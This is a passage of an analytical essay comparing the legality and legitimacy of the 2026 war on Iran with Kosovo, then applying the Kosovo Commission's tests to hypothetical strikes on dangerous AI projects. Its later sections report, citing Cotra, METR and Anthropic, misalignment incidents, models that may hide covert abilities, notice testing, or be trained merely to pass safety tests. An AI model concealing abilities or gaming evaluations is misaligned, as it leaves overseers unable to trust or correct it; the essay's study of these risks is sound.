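D'Alessandra sorts the reasons American officials gave for the war into three groups: protecting Iranians from their government, replacing that government, and self-defense. Trump urged Iranians to "take over your government", while Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, denied that regime change was the aim. D'Alessandra doubts that protecting Iranians was the main purpose, because the killing of protesters had peaked a month before the attack. Attacking Iran to punish it for those killings would also be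 unlawful.

Fear of Iran's weapons technology was only part of the case for the strikes. Trump again cited the nuclear program that he said he had already obliterated, and warned that Iran would soon have missiles able to reach the United States. But his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress in mid-March that Iran could begin to develop such missiles before 2035 if it tried.

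The formal legal claim was self-defense. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 28 February that Iran's hostility and support for terrorism over 47 years amounted to a series of armed attacks. In a letter to the Council on 10 March, the report that Article 51 requires, the United States repeated this claim and also cited the defense of Israel. It added that it was already in an "ongoing international armed conflict" with Iran. Israel said that it, too, was already in such a conflict with Iran.

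Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave another version on 2 March and later withdrew it. He said that Israel was going to attack anyway and Iran would have retaliated against American forces, so the United States struck first. The legal scholar Eliav Lieblich, whom D'Alessandra quotes, replies that a state involved in the first attack cannot claim to be pre-empting the response to it. Such a state would have to stop taking part and use any influence it had over its ally to prevent the attack.

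Few lawyers accepted any of these claims. Finucane (2026), a former State Department attorney, found in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* that the American letter identified no legal basis for the attack. D'Alessandra points out that the two countries had not been in active hostilities just before 28 February. Even Schmitt, writing with two colleagues before the war began, thought the argument he had been willing to consider in June was no longer available.

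### How governments and the UN reacted

Governments, at least in the West, were much less critical than the lawyers. Australia and Canada supported the operation within hours, as did Ukraine, Albania and the secretary general of NATO. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said he supported it with regret, because the attacks were inconsistent with international law. Lloyd Axworthy, who as foreign minister had started the commission behind R2P, thought Carney should have denounced the attacks.

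Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand supported the political aims of the attack but declined to judge whether it was legal. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said that legal classifications would have little effect and that "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that international law was not the only framework for judging the situation.

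Belgium came closest to repeating the Kosovo verdict. In 2026 its foreign minister, Maxime Prévot, conceded that the operation, which other states were carrying out, did not comply with international norms, but he called it "justified for global security". In 1999 Belgium had been the ally that argued most explicitly that the bombing of Yugoslavia was lawful.

Other Western governments objected. Spain was the first EU member to oppose the attack strongly, and Trump threatened the country with sanctions. Italy later denied that the operation was legal too. France criticized it on legal grounds but blamed Iran for the wider escalation.

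Reactions outside the West were more critical. China and Russia condemned the attack, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's response. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the American and Israeli airstrikes violated the Charter.

On 12 March the Security Council adopted a resolution condemning Iran's strikes on the Gulf states and Jordan as a breach of international law. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) points out that the resolution did not mention the American and Israeli bombing, although the lawfulness of a counterstrike depends partly on the attack that prompted it. Iran's strikes on uninvolved countries were probably unlawful whether or not the bombing was lawful. The Council's silence about the bombing shows little, because the United States could veto any criticism of itself or Israel.

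### Shany and Cohen's explanation

Shany and Cohen wrote in the first days of the war, when the gap between the lawyers and the politicians was already plain. They partly accept the explanation that governments no longer care about the law on force, and they agree that leaders were reluctant to upset Trump. But they think the gap also arose because many observers no longer saw the Iranian government as a legitimate member of the international community after it killed thousands of protesters and threatened its neighbors.

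On this account, governments were reasoning as they had over Kosovo, the chemical weapons strikes in Syria and the West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone. They saw a just cause and an unjust target, and the attackers' claim of self-defense gave the operation "some vestige of legality". The Council's long failure to deal with Iran also made governments more willing to read the rules loosely. Shany and Cohen do not endorse this reasoning, and they acknowledge that leaders disagree about morality and that the law is supposed to give them a common standard.

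They also see signs of an older doctrine, the right of self-preservation. Nineteenth-century jurists held that a state's first duty was to survive and that this duty could override its other obligations. States used the idea to excuse preventive attacks and intervention in their neighbors' affairs. Most lawyers believe the UN Charter replaced it, but in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake.

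Israel's position shows why the doctrine might return. Iran's leaders have called for Israel's destruction for decades and have funded missiles, armed groups and a nuclear program that could help bring it about. Under the usual reading of Article 51, Israel must wait until an attack is at least imminent. The Security Council could have acted earlier but did not. Shany and Cohen sympathize with a state in this position but consider a right of self-preservation "highly problematic" because any government could abuse it. They would rather have international institutions deal with such threats before they become existential.

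Others judge whether an attack is "illegal but legitimate," so the attacker has to persuade them. A right of self-preservation would instead let a state that fears for its survival judge for itself. MIRI's claim that ASI threatens every party's survival has the same structure as an argument from self-preservation.

### "Aggression, plain and simple"

The law professors Tom Dannenbaum and Rebecca Hamilton replied on 9 March in *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026). They wrote that the United States and Israel had launched a war of aggression, and that neither of the two doctrines helps to explain or excuse it.

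The first argument is about procedure. The attackers did not ask the Security Council for authorization, and in Dannenbaum and Hamilton's view they would not have won nine votes even without a veto. They also did not go to the General Assembly under Uniting for Peace or seek any other organization's approval. If Iran's government really had almost no support left, it should have been the easiest possible target to win votes against. The two conclude that the attackers' failure to try shows how weak the case for the strikes was.

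This is a strong argument, but it also counts against NATO, which sought neither body's approval in 1999. NATO had more support than the attackers of 2026, since nineteen governments agreed to the bombing and a majority of the Council declined to condemn it. A critic who considers the lack of votes decisive against the Iran war should also hold it against the Kosovo war.

Their next argument is more specific to Iran. A state that breaks a rule in order to change it must offer a new rule that everyone could use, and neither the United States nor Israel did. If a government may attack anyone who threatens it, or any regime that commits atrocities, others could use the same rule against both of them. Dannenbaum and Hamilton think the two governments simply believed the law should not apply to them, and cite Trump's remark that only his "own morality" limits his power.

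They also deny that the war resembled a humanitarian intervention. The few governments that accept such interventions, above all Britain's, require the force to be narrowly tailored to an urgent humanitarian aim. This campaign had killed an estimated 1,205 civilians by early March and struck hospitals, schools and a desalination plant. The attackers also had not exhausted peaceful means, since the United States had withdrawn from an agreement meant to keep Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

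Dannenbaum and Hamilton have the better case on whether the attack was justified. They are less convincing on how other governments reacted, which is mainly what Shany and Cohen were trying to explain. A foreign minister can call a war justified when it was not, and Prévot called this one justified while admitting the breach. He reasoned as Shany and Cohen described, though that reasoning fits the facts of the war badly.

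### The case that the war was lawful

A minority of lawyers denied that the attackers had broken the law. The Lawfire post *Three independent justifications* makes the fullest case for this view.

The first is that the United States and Iran were already at war. Geoffrey Corn and Orde Kittrie make this case in JINSA's *You bet this is a war of choice*, citing the killing of 603 American soldiers in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, 241 service members in Beirut in 1983 and three soldiers in Jordan in 2024. They argue that if a conflict was under way, the United States did not have to wait for another imminent attack before striking. The Lawfire post adds that the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that the laws of war apply until "a general conclusion of peace", which the United States and Iran have never reached.

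That ruling was about which rules bind soldiers once a conflict exists. It does not follow that either side may resume a large war whenever it likes, even years after the last exchange of fire. Corn and Kittrie say that the right of self-defense lasts until Iran loses the will or the capacity to attack, which may never happen. Iran could use the same argument. American aircraft bombed it in June 2025 and no peace agreement followed, so on this theory Iran could have attacked American bases whenever it chose.

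The second argument stretches the idea of imminence. Many lawyers now accept that a threat can be imminent if the victim is about to lose its last chance to prevent it. Rubio said that within a year or eighteen months Iran would have so many missiles and drones that nobody could stop it from doing what it wanted. Iran's air defenses were in ruins after June, and it was trying to buy new ones from China and Russia. These facts show that February 2026 was a convenient time to attack, but the two governments also needed evidence that Iran was going to launch an attack to show that this was the last chance to prevent one. D'Alessandra found that they had produced none by the end of March.

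The third argument is humanitarian. The post's author concedes that R2P never became a legal authority to use force without the Security Council, but cites Kosovo as a case where key states supported an intervention anyway. He thinks the January massacre "may be one of those very rare instances" that justify another. The massacre's size supports him, since it was much larger than the killing in Kosovo before NATO's bombing and would easily have met the Commission's condition of severe human rights violations. But the Commission also required that protecting victims be the war's overriding aim, and neither government fought in a way that suggested it was.

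The post suggests that several justifications may combine "into a mutually supporting whole", much as Lord Robertson defended the Kosovo war with a list of considerations. It also quotes the law professor Julian Ku, who wants lawyers to weigh the gravity of a threat, the necessity of the response, the danger to civilians and the effect on international order. These are sensible factors for judging legitimacy, but using them to decide whether an attack is lawful would remove the Charter's line between lawful and unlawful force, because almost any government could cite something in support of its attack.

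### Why Kosovo passed Evans's test and Iran failed

Supporters of the Kosovo war who opposed the war on Iran had to explain the difference. Duck of Minerva's *Iran and the shadow of the Kosovo intervention* (2026) recalls a professor who used to tell students that no liberal could consistently support NATO's war and oppose the invasion of Iraq, since both had humanitarian goals and lacked the Council's permission. Some commentators accepted the comparison and defended the strikes on Iran. *To some, legally problematic strikes on Iran clear a higher bar* (Sharon, 2026) cites experts who argued that a dogmatic approach to international law fails against tyranny.

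Gareth Evans, who helped write the 2001 criteria for R2P, answered on 4 March in *When Is an Illegal War Morally Defensible?* (Project Syndicate, 2026). He thought the attack was flagrantly illegal, since Iran posed no threat imminent enough to justify it, and he believed the attackers had acted because Iran was weak. But he took the moral case seriously. He compared the January massacre to the 1990s atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans, and he thought perhaps most Iranians welcomed the war at first.

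Evans then asked whether the war met the conditions that, in his view, had persuaded skeptics about Kosovo. One was motive, and he thought NATO had acted out of real concern for civilians, whereas Netanyahu wanted to eliminate a security threat and Trump might have wanted anything from military glory to a distraction from scandal. Bad motives can still produce good results, so Evans also asked whether the war would do more good than harm. He saw no plan for ending it. Air power alone had not produced a good government in Libya, and ground troops had done little better in Afghanistan and Iraq.

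Evans's remaining condition was that the attackers respect the law even as they broke it. In Kosovo, NATO's governments had claimed exceptional reasons for breaching the Charter rather than treating it as irrelevant. Trump had told *The New York Times* in January, "I don't need international law." Evans considers that contempt more dangerous than an occasional breach.

Evans is right about Iran but too generous about Kosovo. He calls NATO's motives wholly humanitarian and its bombing effective, although the Commission found that the motives were mixed and that the bombing failed to prevent the expulsions. He also writes that most of the world found the campaign morally defensible, despite the protests from developing countries. Kosovo would pass less easily if he judged it as strictly as he judges the Iran war, but it would still compare much better than Iran.

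The condition about respect for law is also harder to apply than it looks. Shany and Cohen consider it a good sign that the United States and Israel defended themselves in traditional legal language. The United States did make a clearer legal claim in its letter than NATO as a whole ever did. But a government can cite the law in such a letter while its president dismisses that law. And a claim of self-defense that few lawyers believe may damage the rule more than openly admitting an exception would.

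In January 2026, the United States seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Unlike in Iran, it did not claim to be stopping a nuclear program, and it quickly struck a deal with Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez. American intelligence agencies reportedly judged that she would cooperate with Washington and keep order better than the democratic opposition could. Evans lists the seizure with Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example of disdain for international law, and he says the new government is just as authoritarian as the old one. The operation was far smaller than the war on Iran and succeeded more quickly. But leaving Maduro's deputy in charge made it very hard to argue that the United States had acted on behalf of Venezuelans.

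### Acceptance, alliance or fear

The mild reactions to the Iran war would support a revival of "illegal but legitimate" only if governments thought the attack was right. Dannenbaum and Hamilton offer two other explanations: some allies were too weak to stand up to Trump, and others liked the prospect of a good outcome too much to object.

There is evidence for all of these. Trump's threat against Spain showed what allies might risk by objecting. Merz spoke of not lecturing allies and said that Germany shared many of their goals but could not achieve them itself. The statements by Prévot and the Belgian defense minister, Theo Francken, who called the operation "absolutely justified", sound more like real approval. Carney's regret is harder to interpret, since Canada had a lot to lose from a quarrel with Washington.

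Alliance is probably the main reason governments supported the attack, because support came mainly from those with close ties to the United States. Fear of losing American protection cannot fully explain the support, since Spain, Italy and France depend on that protection through NATO and still criticized the attack. Critics had loyalties too, and Shany and Cohen point out that some states that condemned this war had not condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

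A better test would be whether the same governments would accept such an attack from a state they distrusted. None of them said Iran, Russia or China could bomb a hostile neighbor's weapons program on the same grounds. Their statements are also poor evidence for a new customary right, because Germany and the Netherlands avoided the legal question, and Belgium and Canada said the attack did not comply with the law.

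These reactions also came very early, mostly within days of the first strikes and before anyone knew what the war would achieve.

### The war by December 2026

The two sides announced a ceasefire in April. In mid-June they signed a memorandum that extended it by 60 days, according to Reuters' *US-Iran Deal to be Public Soon, Permanent Truce Still Pending* (2026). Under the memorandum, Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions so that Iran could sell its oil freely. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) called the waiver a major American concession. New attacks followed within days. The sides then agreed to stop again and resume talks, according to an American official cited in RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. By August, two large diplomatic efforts had brought pauses in the fighting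 but no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026).

ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that in early December the talks were stalled and the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though at a much lower level than in the spring. The United States was blockading Iranian ports and had redirected at least 163 vessels. Iran had set seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Trump said he no longer needed an agreement. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that he also said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

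So far the outcome supports Evans's doubts. The Islamic Republic is still in power, and CBS News reported that in mid-November UN inspectors were still pressing for access to a key nuclear site. After two bombing campaigns in eight months, the attackers still needed Iran's cooperation to find out what remained of the program. They destroyed a large part of Iran's armed forces, however, and a defender of the war could argue that Iran is less dangerous as a result.

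Guterres said on 1 December that the attack was "a clear miscalculation" and should not have happened. Iran's foreign ministry found this far too weak. Its spokesman, Esmaeil Baqaei, called the war a stark violation of Article 2(4) that everyone should condemn (Ya Libnan, *Live Updates*, 2026).

On the first day of the war, an American airstrike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed at least 156 civilians. The most serious UN finding about the war came in September, when a fact-finding mission created by the Human Rights Council concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's war crimes reasoning, although its author considers the whole war a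 crime of aggression. The Kosovo Commission wanted states that claim legitimacy to follow the laws of war more strictly than usual, so the school strike would count heavily against this war even if it was not a war crime.

No international court appears to have ruled on whether the United States and Israel were entitled to attack. The International Criminal Court cannot try Americans for aggression, because its rules exclude nationals of countries that have not joined. Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, told the state broadcaster in July that his government would pursue a war crimes case even if it took years, according to Press TV's *Iran will pursue war crimes cases against aggressors for years if needed* (2026).

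## December 2026: The Kosovo tests applied to a dangerous AI project

No government appears to have attacked an AI project out of fear of the AI itself, so anyone applying the Kosovo Commission's principles to such an attack has to use hypothetical cases. Two cases cover most of the possibilities.

In the small-state case, the United States and China lead an agreement that bans the development of ASI, and obey it themselves. A small country without nuclear weapons stays out, collects smuggled chips, lets a company train a system far above the agreed limits, and turns inspectors away. Russia vetoes a Security Council resolution authorizing force, and the coalition destroys the data center anyway. The case has to include the veto because an authorized attack would be lawful, and nobody would need the Commission's verdict of "illegal but legitimate."

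In the great-power case, the project is in a permanent member of the Security Council or in a close ally that member has promised to defend. That member vetoes any Council action, and a coalition led by another nuclear power bombs the project.

| Principle | Small non-nuclear state | Permanent member or close ally |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold: severe, sustained abuse or state collapse | Fails. The government is not abusing its people, the state has not collapsed, and the harm is a forecast. | Fails for the same reasons. |
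| Threshold: protecting victims is the overriding aim | Doubtful. The aim is protective, but there are no identifiable victims, and the attackers are also protecting themselves. | Weaker. The attackers also gain by crippling a rival's AI industry. |
| Threshold: a method likely to end the danger quickly and spare civilians | Can pass. The coalition can destroy one data center in a night, provided nobody has copied the system elsewhere. | Fails. The host can rebuild or disperse the project, and may retaliate with nuclear weapons. |
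| Serious attempt at a peaceful solution | Can pass. The coalition can offer access to safe AI in return for inspections. | Can pass, but only if the attackers offer to accept the same limits. |
| Veto cast, or expected with no practical appeal to the General Assembly | Passes, because Russia has cast a veto. | Passes, but proves little, since the host or its protector can always veto. |
| Lesser measures tried, and delay dangerous | Can pass. Everyone can see whether chip controls and sanctions have failed, though the danger of delay is hard to prove. | Harder. Sanctions do less to a large economy, and the attackers may need its trade. |
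| Collective support | Strong. Rival powers agree, and most states have joined the ban. | Weak. Most governments would side with their allies. |
| No condemnation by a principal UN organ | Probably passes. The United States and China can block the Council, so only the Assembly or the Court could condemn them. | Uncertain. A coalition member's veto may protect it in the Council, but the Assembly could well condemn the attack. |
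| Stricter respect for the laws of war | Can pass if the site is isolated and has few staff. | Unlikely. The same data centers may serve hospitals and banks, and the fighting could spread. |
| No territorial or economic goals, and prompt withdrawal | Can pass if the coalition destroys the chips instead of keeping them. | Hard to show, because competitors profit from any damage to a leading AI industry. |
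| Resources for rebuilding | Can pass at modest cost, by paying for damage and restoring power. | Fails if the war spreads. Nobody could promise to repair the results of a nuclear exchange. |

The attack on the small state does well on most of the contextual principles but fails the first threshold principle. The thresholds are mandatory, so on a strict reading neither attack is legitimate. But the Commission was thinking of massacres and collapsed states, and a coalition could reply that the danger from an AI project needs a different threshold.

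### What carries over from Kosovo

The last-resort test applies fairly well to a dangerous AI project. Only a few manufacturers make the advanced chips, so a coalition can cut off supplies and impose sanctions, then see whether the project continues before using force. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, also suggest offering states that join the agreement security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. That offer would be much easier to accept than the terms at Rambouillet, which included admitting foreign troops.

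Collective support for force against a dangerous AI project could be stronger than it was for NATO's campaign. The nineteen governments that bombed Yugoslavia were allies, whereas the United States and China are rivals that rarely agree on using force. Smaller countries might still see two great powers protecting their lead in AI, much as participants in Johannesburg saw humanitarian intervention as a tool of the West. The two powers' best answer to that suspicion would be that they had stopped their own work on ASI and let others verify it.

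A strike could also have narrower aims than NATO's campaign did in 1999. Bombing could not stop Serbian forces from driving people out of their villages, but it can destroy chips, and a coalition can say in advance exactly what would end the attack.

The need to act early removes some of this advantage. Scher and colleagues stress that governments must stop a dangerous system before anyone has trained it, because afterwards they would also have to control its use. A coalition would therefore want to strike when it knows least about what the system could do. If it waits for better evidence, the developers may finish the system and copy it to other computers, after which bombing the data center would achieve little.

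### Predicted and actual harm

The Commission's first condition limited intervention to very grave harm and required interveners to cite something that had already happened. The threat from a system that could kill everyone is easily grave enough, but the coalition can cite nothing comparable that has already happened.

NATO also acted partly on a forecast, but it had much more evidence for it. *The Kosovo Report* found that governments had known of the impending conflict since the early 1990s. They had watched Belgrade try to change the province's ethnic makeup and had seen what Serb forces did in Bosnia. Nobody has built an ASI, so predictions about one rely on theory and on the misbehavior of weaker systems.

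There was plenty of such misbehavior in 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a "recent wave of misalignment incidents", after which two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. The incidents are good evidence that developers do not fully control their systems, but they are far from showing that a particular project would cause mass death.

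A dangerous AI project would also have no existing victims for a strike to rescue. The Kosovo Albanians could ask for help and later judge whether they had received it. In the small-state case, the people living near the data center would bear most of the risk from the bombs and benefit no more than anyone else. Their government has not abused them, so the coalition could not argue that it had lost the protection of sovereignty by doing so. The coalition's claim would be closer to self-defense against a reckless neighbor.

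Scher and colleagues suggest, in a footnote to their draft, that states could explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately seek to develop ASI "at the expense of the people of Earth". This would bring some projects closer to the Commission's trigger and to R2P's list of crimes. But it would not cover most real developers, who believe they are helping humanity.

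Requiring actual deaths would still be absurd if the first disaster might be too large to recover from. The 2001 ICISS report accepted that states may act on feared deaths when the evidence is clear, and a coalition could reasonably propose acting on clear evidence that a specific AI project is about to produce a system likely to kill large numbers of people abroad. The case would be stronger if an earlier version of the system had already killed people and its developers had carried on. Either way, the coalition would have to prove much more about the project than anyone can currently prove about an AI system.

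### What a coalition could know

Experts disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be. According to Scher and colleagues, many put the chance that it will cause human extinction at around 10 percent. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are a good reason to regulate AI, but they concern the technology in general, and a coalition needs evidence about the particular building it intends to destroy.

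Evaluators find such evidence hard to produce even when the developer cooperates. METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) accepts the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it calls Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers worked only from that report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it redacted nothing.

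Anthropic had acknowledged some of the difficulty. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations the possibility that models have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale, and that they notice more often than expected when they are being tested.

An attacker has to show that a project is dangerous, and a failure to prove the project safe does not show that. A coalition could quote METR's review to argue, correctly, that nobody can rule out a catastrophe, but it would still have to show the danger.

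Anthropic shared extensive nonpublic data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but METR still found several plausible interpretations of much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The uncertainty is also growing, since METR's researchers find that the relevant abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

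Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies may have trained their models just to do well on the existing tests. If expert evaluators can't determine this with a company's cooperation, a coalition relying on satellites, intercepted messages and defectors is unlikely to determine it for a hostile project.

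Outsiders can observe chips and electricity more easily than they can judge what a system can do, which is one reason the MIRI draft limits computing power. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives reasons to rely less on computing power as a measure of capability. It reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of the company's computing were usually too high. If outsiders overestimate the computing behind well-known commercial products, they could easily make the same mistake about a secret project.

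Algorithmic progress also makes smaller clusters more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take 10^24, the draft's limit. Some advances come in jumps. The transformer design behind today's language models brought about two years' worth of progress, according to the same research. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, but its drafters admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice.

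Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A large hidden cluster would be a good reason to demand an inspection. But it would not show what the owners were building, and a country without one could still be dangerous.

Developers are looking for better measures. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan sees value in this but points out that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks loss is a much better guide than computing alone. But a foreign government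 cannot measure loss without access to the model or the developer's records.

### An illustration of false alarms

Suppose, using invented numbers, that intelligence agencies are watching 1,000 suspicious sites and that 20 of them are building forbidden systems. The agencies flag 90 percent of those 20, but also 5 percent of the other 980. That makes 67 flagged sites, of which 18 are building forbidden systems and 49 are not. A coalition that bombed all 67 would be wrong about 73 percent of the time.

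The result depends heavily on how rare real violations are. If 20 percent of the sites had violations, the same methods would be correct about 82 percent of the time.

If a separate method with the same error rates checked the 67 flagged sites, about 16 guilty and 2 or 3 innocent ones would remain, so roughly 87 percent of the remaining sites would be guilty. However, about four real projects would escape instead of two. The improvement also depends on the two methods making different mistakes. Two agencies that both study electricity use may be fooled by the same innocent data center, so the second check should use different evidence, such as an inspection or testimony from staff.

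It often makes sense for regulators to tolerate false alarms. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose rules for limiting the computing that companies use to make AI more capable, and they would rather count some harmless work by mistake than miss work that speeds up progress. Such a mistake loses a company some computing time, but a coalition that makes the same mistake with missiles kills people and may start a war.

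Someone who fears extinction may accept the false alarms anyway. If a forbidden project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, each flagged site in the example has about a 2.7 percent chance of doing so. With eight billion people alive, that is more than 200 million expected deaths per site, far more than any single airstrike would cause.

This calculation justifies too much. A 1 in 10,000 chance that a project would cause human extinction still amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, which would seem to justify bombing a site that is almost certainly harmless. The calculation also assumes that bombing would remove the danger and that the only alternative is doing nothing. In most cases the coalition could first demand an inspection, which does far less harm than a strike and would reveal many of the false alarms.

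### How a rival could use the claim

Any government could make the same calculation about a competitor's laboratory. A state that was two years behind in AI and wanted to cripple the leader could quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent. It could also cite the survey of AI researchers and METR's doubts about Anthropic's report. It could then bomb the leader's data centers, claim to be protecting humanity, and continue its own project, which it would describe as more careful.

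The attacker would not have to lie about any of this evidence. Judges could check Russia's claim of genocide in Ukraine against the facts, but no court could check a claim about what an unfinished AI would have done.

The attacker might be partly sincere. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power. A government that thinks this way may see even a commercial laboratory with no military purpose as a threat to its survival. Other governments could not tell that fear apart from a fear of the AI itself.

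Other states could, however, look at what the attacker does at home. A government that keeps training powerful systems has little standing to say that such systems are too dangerous to exist. Other states should ask whether the attacker has stopped comparable work and opened its own sites to inspection. Few governments would meet this condition just to create a pretext, because they would have to give up a great deal. The United States and China would meet it in the small-state case, provided they were not cheating.

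### When the target is a nuclear power

When a great power hosts the project or protects the host, the law offers no way around its veto, so the world may seem to need the Kosovo model most in that case. An attack could also start a nuclear war, and the Commission thought that states would intervene effectively only where there was no such risk.

Yudkowsky and others who fear extinction reply that even a nuclear war would leave survivors. By their argument, a strike saves lives on average if *p* × *r* is greater than *q* × *k*, counting only people alive today and leaving out smaller harms. Here *p* is the chance that the project, left alone, kills everyone, and *r* is the share of that danger that the strike would remove. *q* is the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and *k* is the share of humanity that the war would kill.

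In another example with invented values, the project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and the strike has a 20 percent chance of starting a war that kills a quarter of humanity. The war's expected death toll is then 5 percent of humanity. A strike that removed 80 percent of the danger would save an expected 8 percent and be worth the risk, while one that removed 30 percent would save only 3 percent, which is less than the war's expected toll.

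The lower figure is more realistic for a great power, which could rebuild the project. A strike could also increase the danger it was meant to remove, because the government would then have every reason to hurry and to put the work under military control. Patell and Guest note that governments afraid of a rival's AI may develop their own more recklessly to keep up.

People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will give the left side of the comparison much more weight, and for them even a small reduction in the danger may justify a war. Their argument is consistent, but it relies completely on estimates of *p* and *r*, which nobody knows how to measure.

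The host's leaders would also die if an uncontrolled AI killed everyone, so evidence strong enough to justify risking nuclear war should have a good chance of persuading them to stop. They may still refuse because they are reckless, or so eager to win that they accept the danger, as Katzke and Futerman fear. But if competent leaders who want to survive see the evidence and are not convinced, the coalition should first check whether its evidence is as strong as it thinks.

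There is more hope of stopping a project run by a close ally, because the protector has less to lose by giving way. If the coalition can persuade the protector that the project endangers everyone, the protector can press its ally to stop, or it can abstain in the Council. An abstention would make lawful authorization possible, so the coalition should focus on persuading the protector before it considers attacking. If the protector stays unconvinced and ready to fight, attacking its ally carries much the same risk as attacking the protector.

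### The draft treaty against the principles

Compared with the Commission's principles, MIRI's draft is strongest on the aims of force, because it bans regime change and the principles do not explicitly do so. The draft also provides for a formal review of each attack, whereas the Commission could rely only on its own report and public opinion.

The draft is weakest on authority, because a strike by a single state could comply with the treaty without meeting the principle of collective support. Its protection of civilians also falls short of the Commission's standard. It has no provision for repairing the damage, although repairs would be fairly cheap after a strike on a single data center and would show that the attackers had no quarrel with the population.

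The draft goes well beyond the Commission on evidence. The host country must give inspectors access within 24 hours once the treaty's Executive Council calls for an inspection. Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors, so neither side can choose a friendly team. Inspectors can make up to twenty visits a year in one country. People who report violations can receive asylum with their families. The asylum offer could be effective, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

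Countries outside the treaty, however, don't have to let the inspectors in, so the coalition would know least about the states it was most likely to bomb. A simple additional rule would forbid a strike on a non-member unless that country had refused an inspection on the same terms that members accept. Refusal would not prove guilt, because governments have other secrets to protect, but it would give the coalition a stronger case than suspicion alone.

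### How a coalition could earn legitimacy

A General Assembly vote before the attack would help most. It would need two-thirds of the members voting, which means 129 votes if all 193 took part and fewer if some abstained. With the United States and China on the same side, the coalition could plausibly win in the small-state case. It could lose if smaller countries saw the ban as a way to keep them behind, and they would be entitled to vote no for that reason.

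The Uniting for Peace resolution does not provide for the General Assembly to recommend force against a mere threat, but the Assembly could find that the project endangers other states and call on the host to admit inspectors by a certain date. A vote on that demand would reveal less about the coalition's plans than a vote on bombing. Advance notice is more harmful with AI than with most weapons programs, because developers can copy a model to another country during the debate. The coalition could reduce that risk by having governments monitor data leaving the site, though it could not rule out copying.

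Published evidence would let governments outside the coalition judge for themselves, and Cotra argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment. But some of the best evidence may be dangerous to publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment, saying its publication could help other developers move faster. Proof that a foreign project was close to ASI might likewise reveal how to build ASI.

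When METR faced this problem, it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A coalition could do the same, and could show the full evidence to experts from countries that had not joined it. Other governments would have to trust those experts, but that is better than having to trust the attackers, as the world had to over Iraq in 2003.

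The experts need more independence than evaluators have usually had. Anthropic could veto the October review, and a coalition with the same power over a technical panel could suppress an inconvenient finding. The draft's Coalition Technical Body has a related weakness, because it belongs to the coalition and must pass everything it learns to the United States and China. A panel chosen partly by states outside the coalition, with the right to publish its conclusion before any attack, would be much more credible. It should also have to say how confident it is and what would change its mind.

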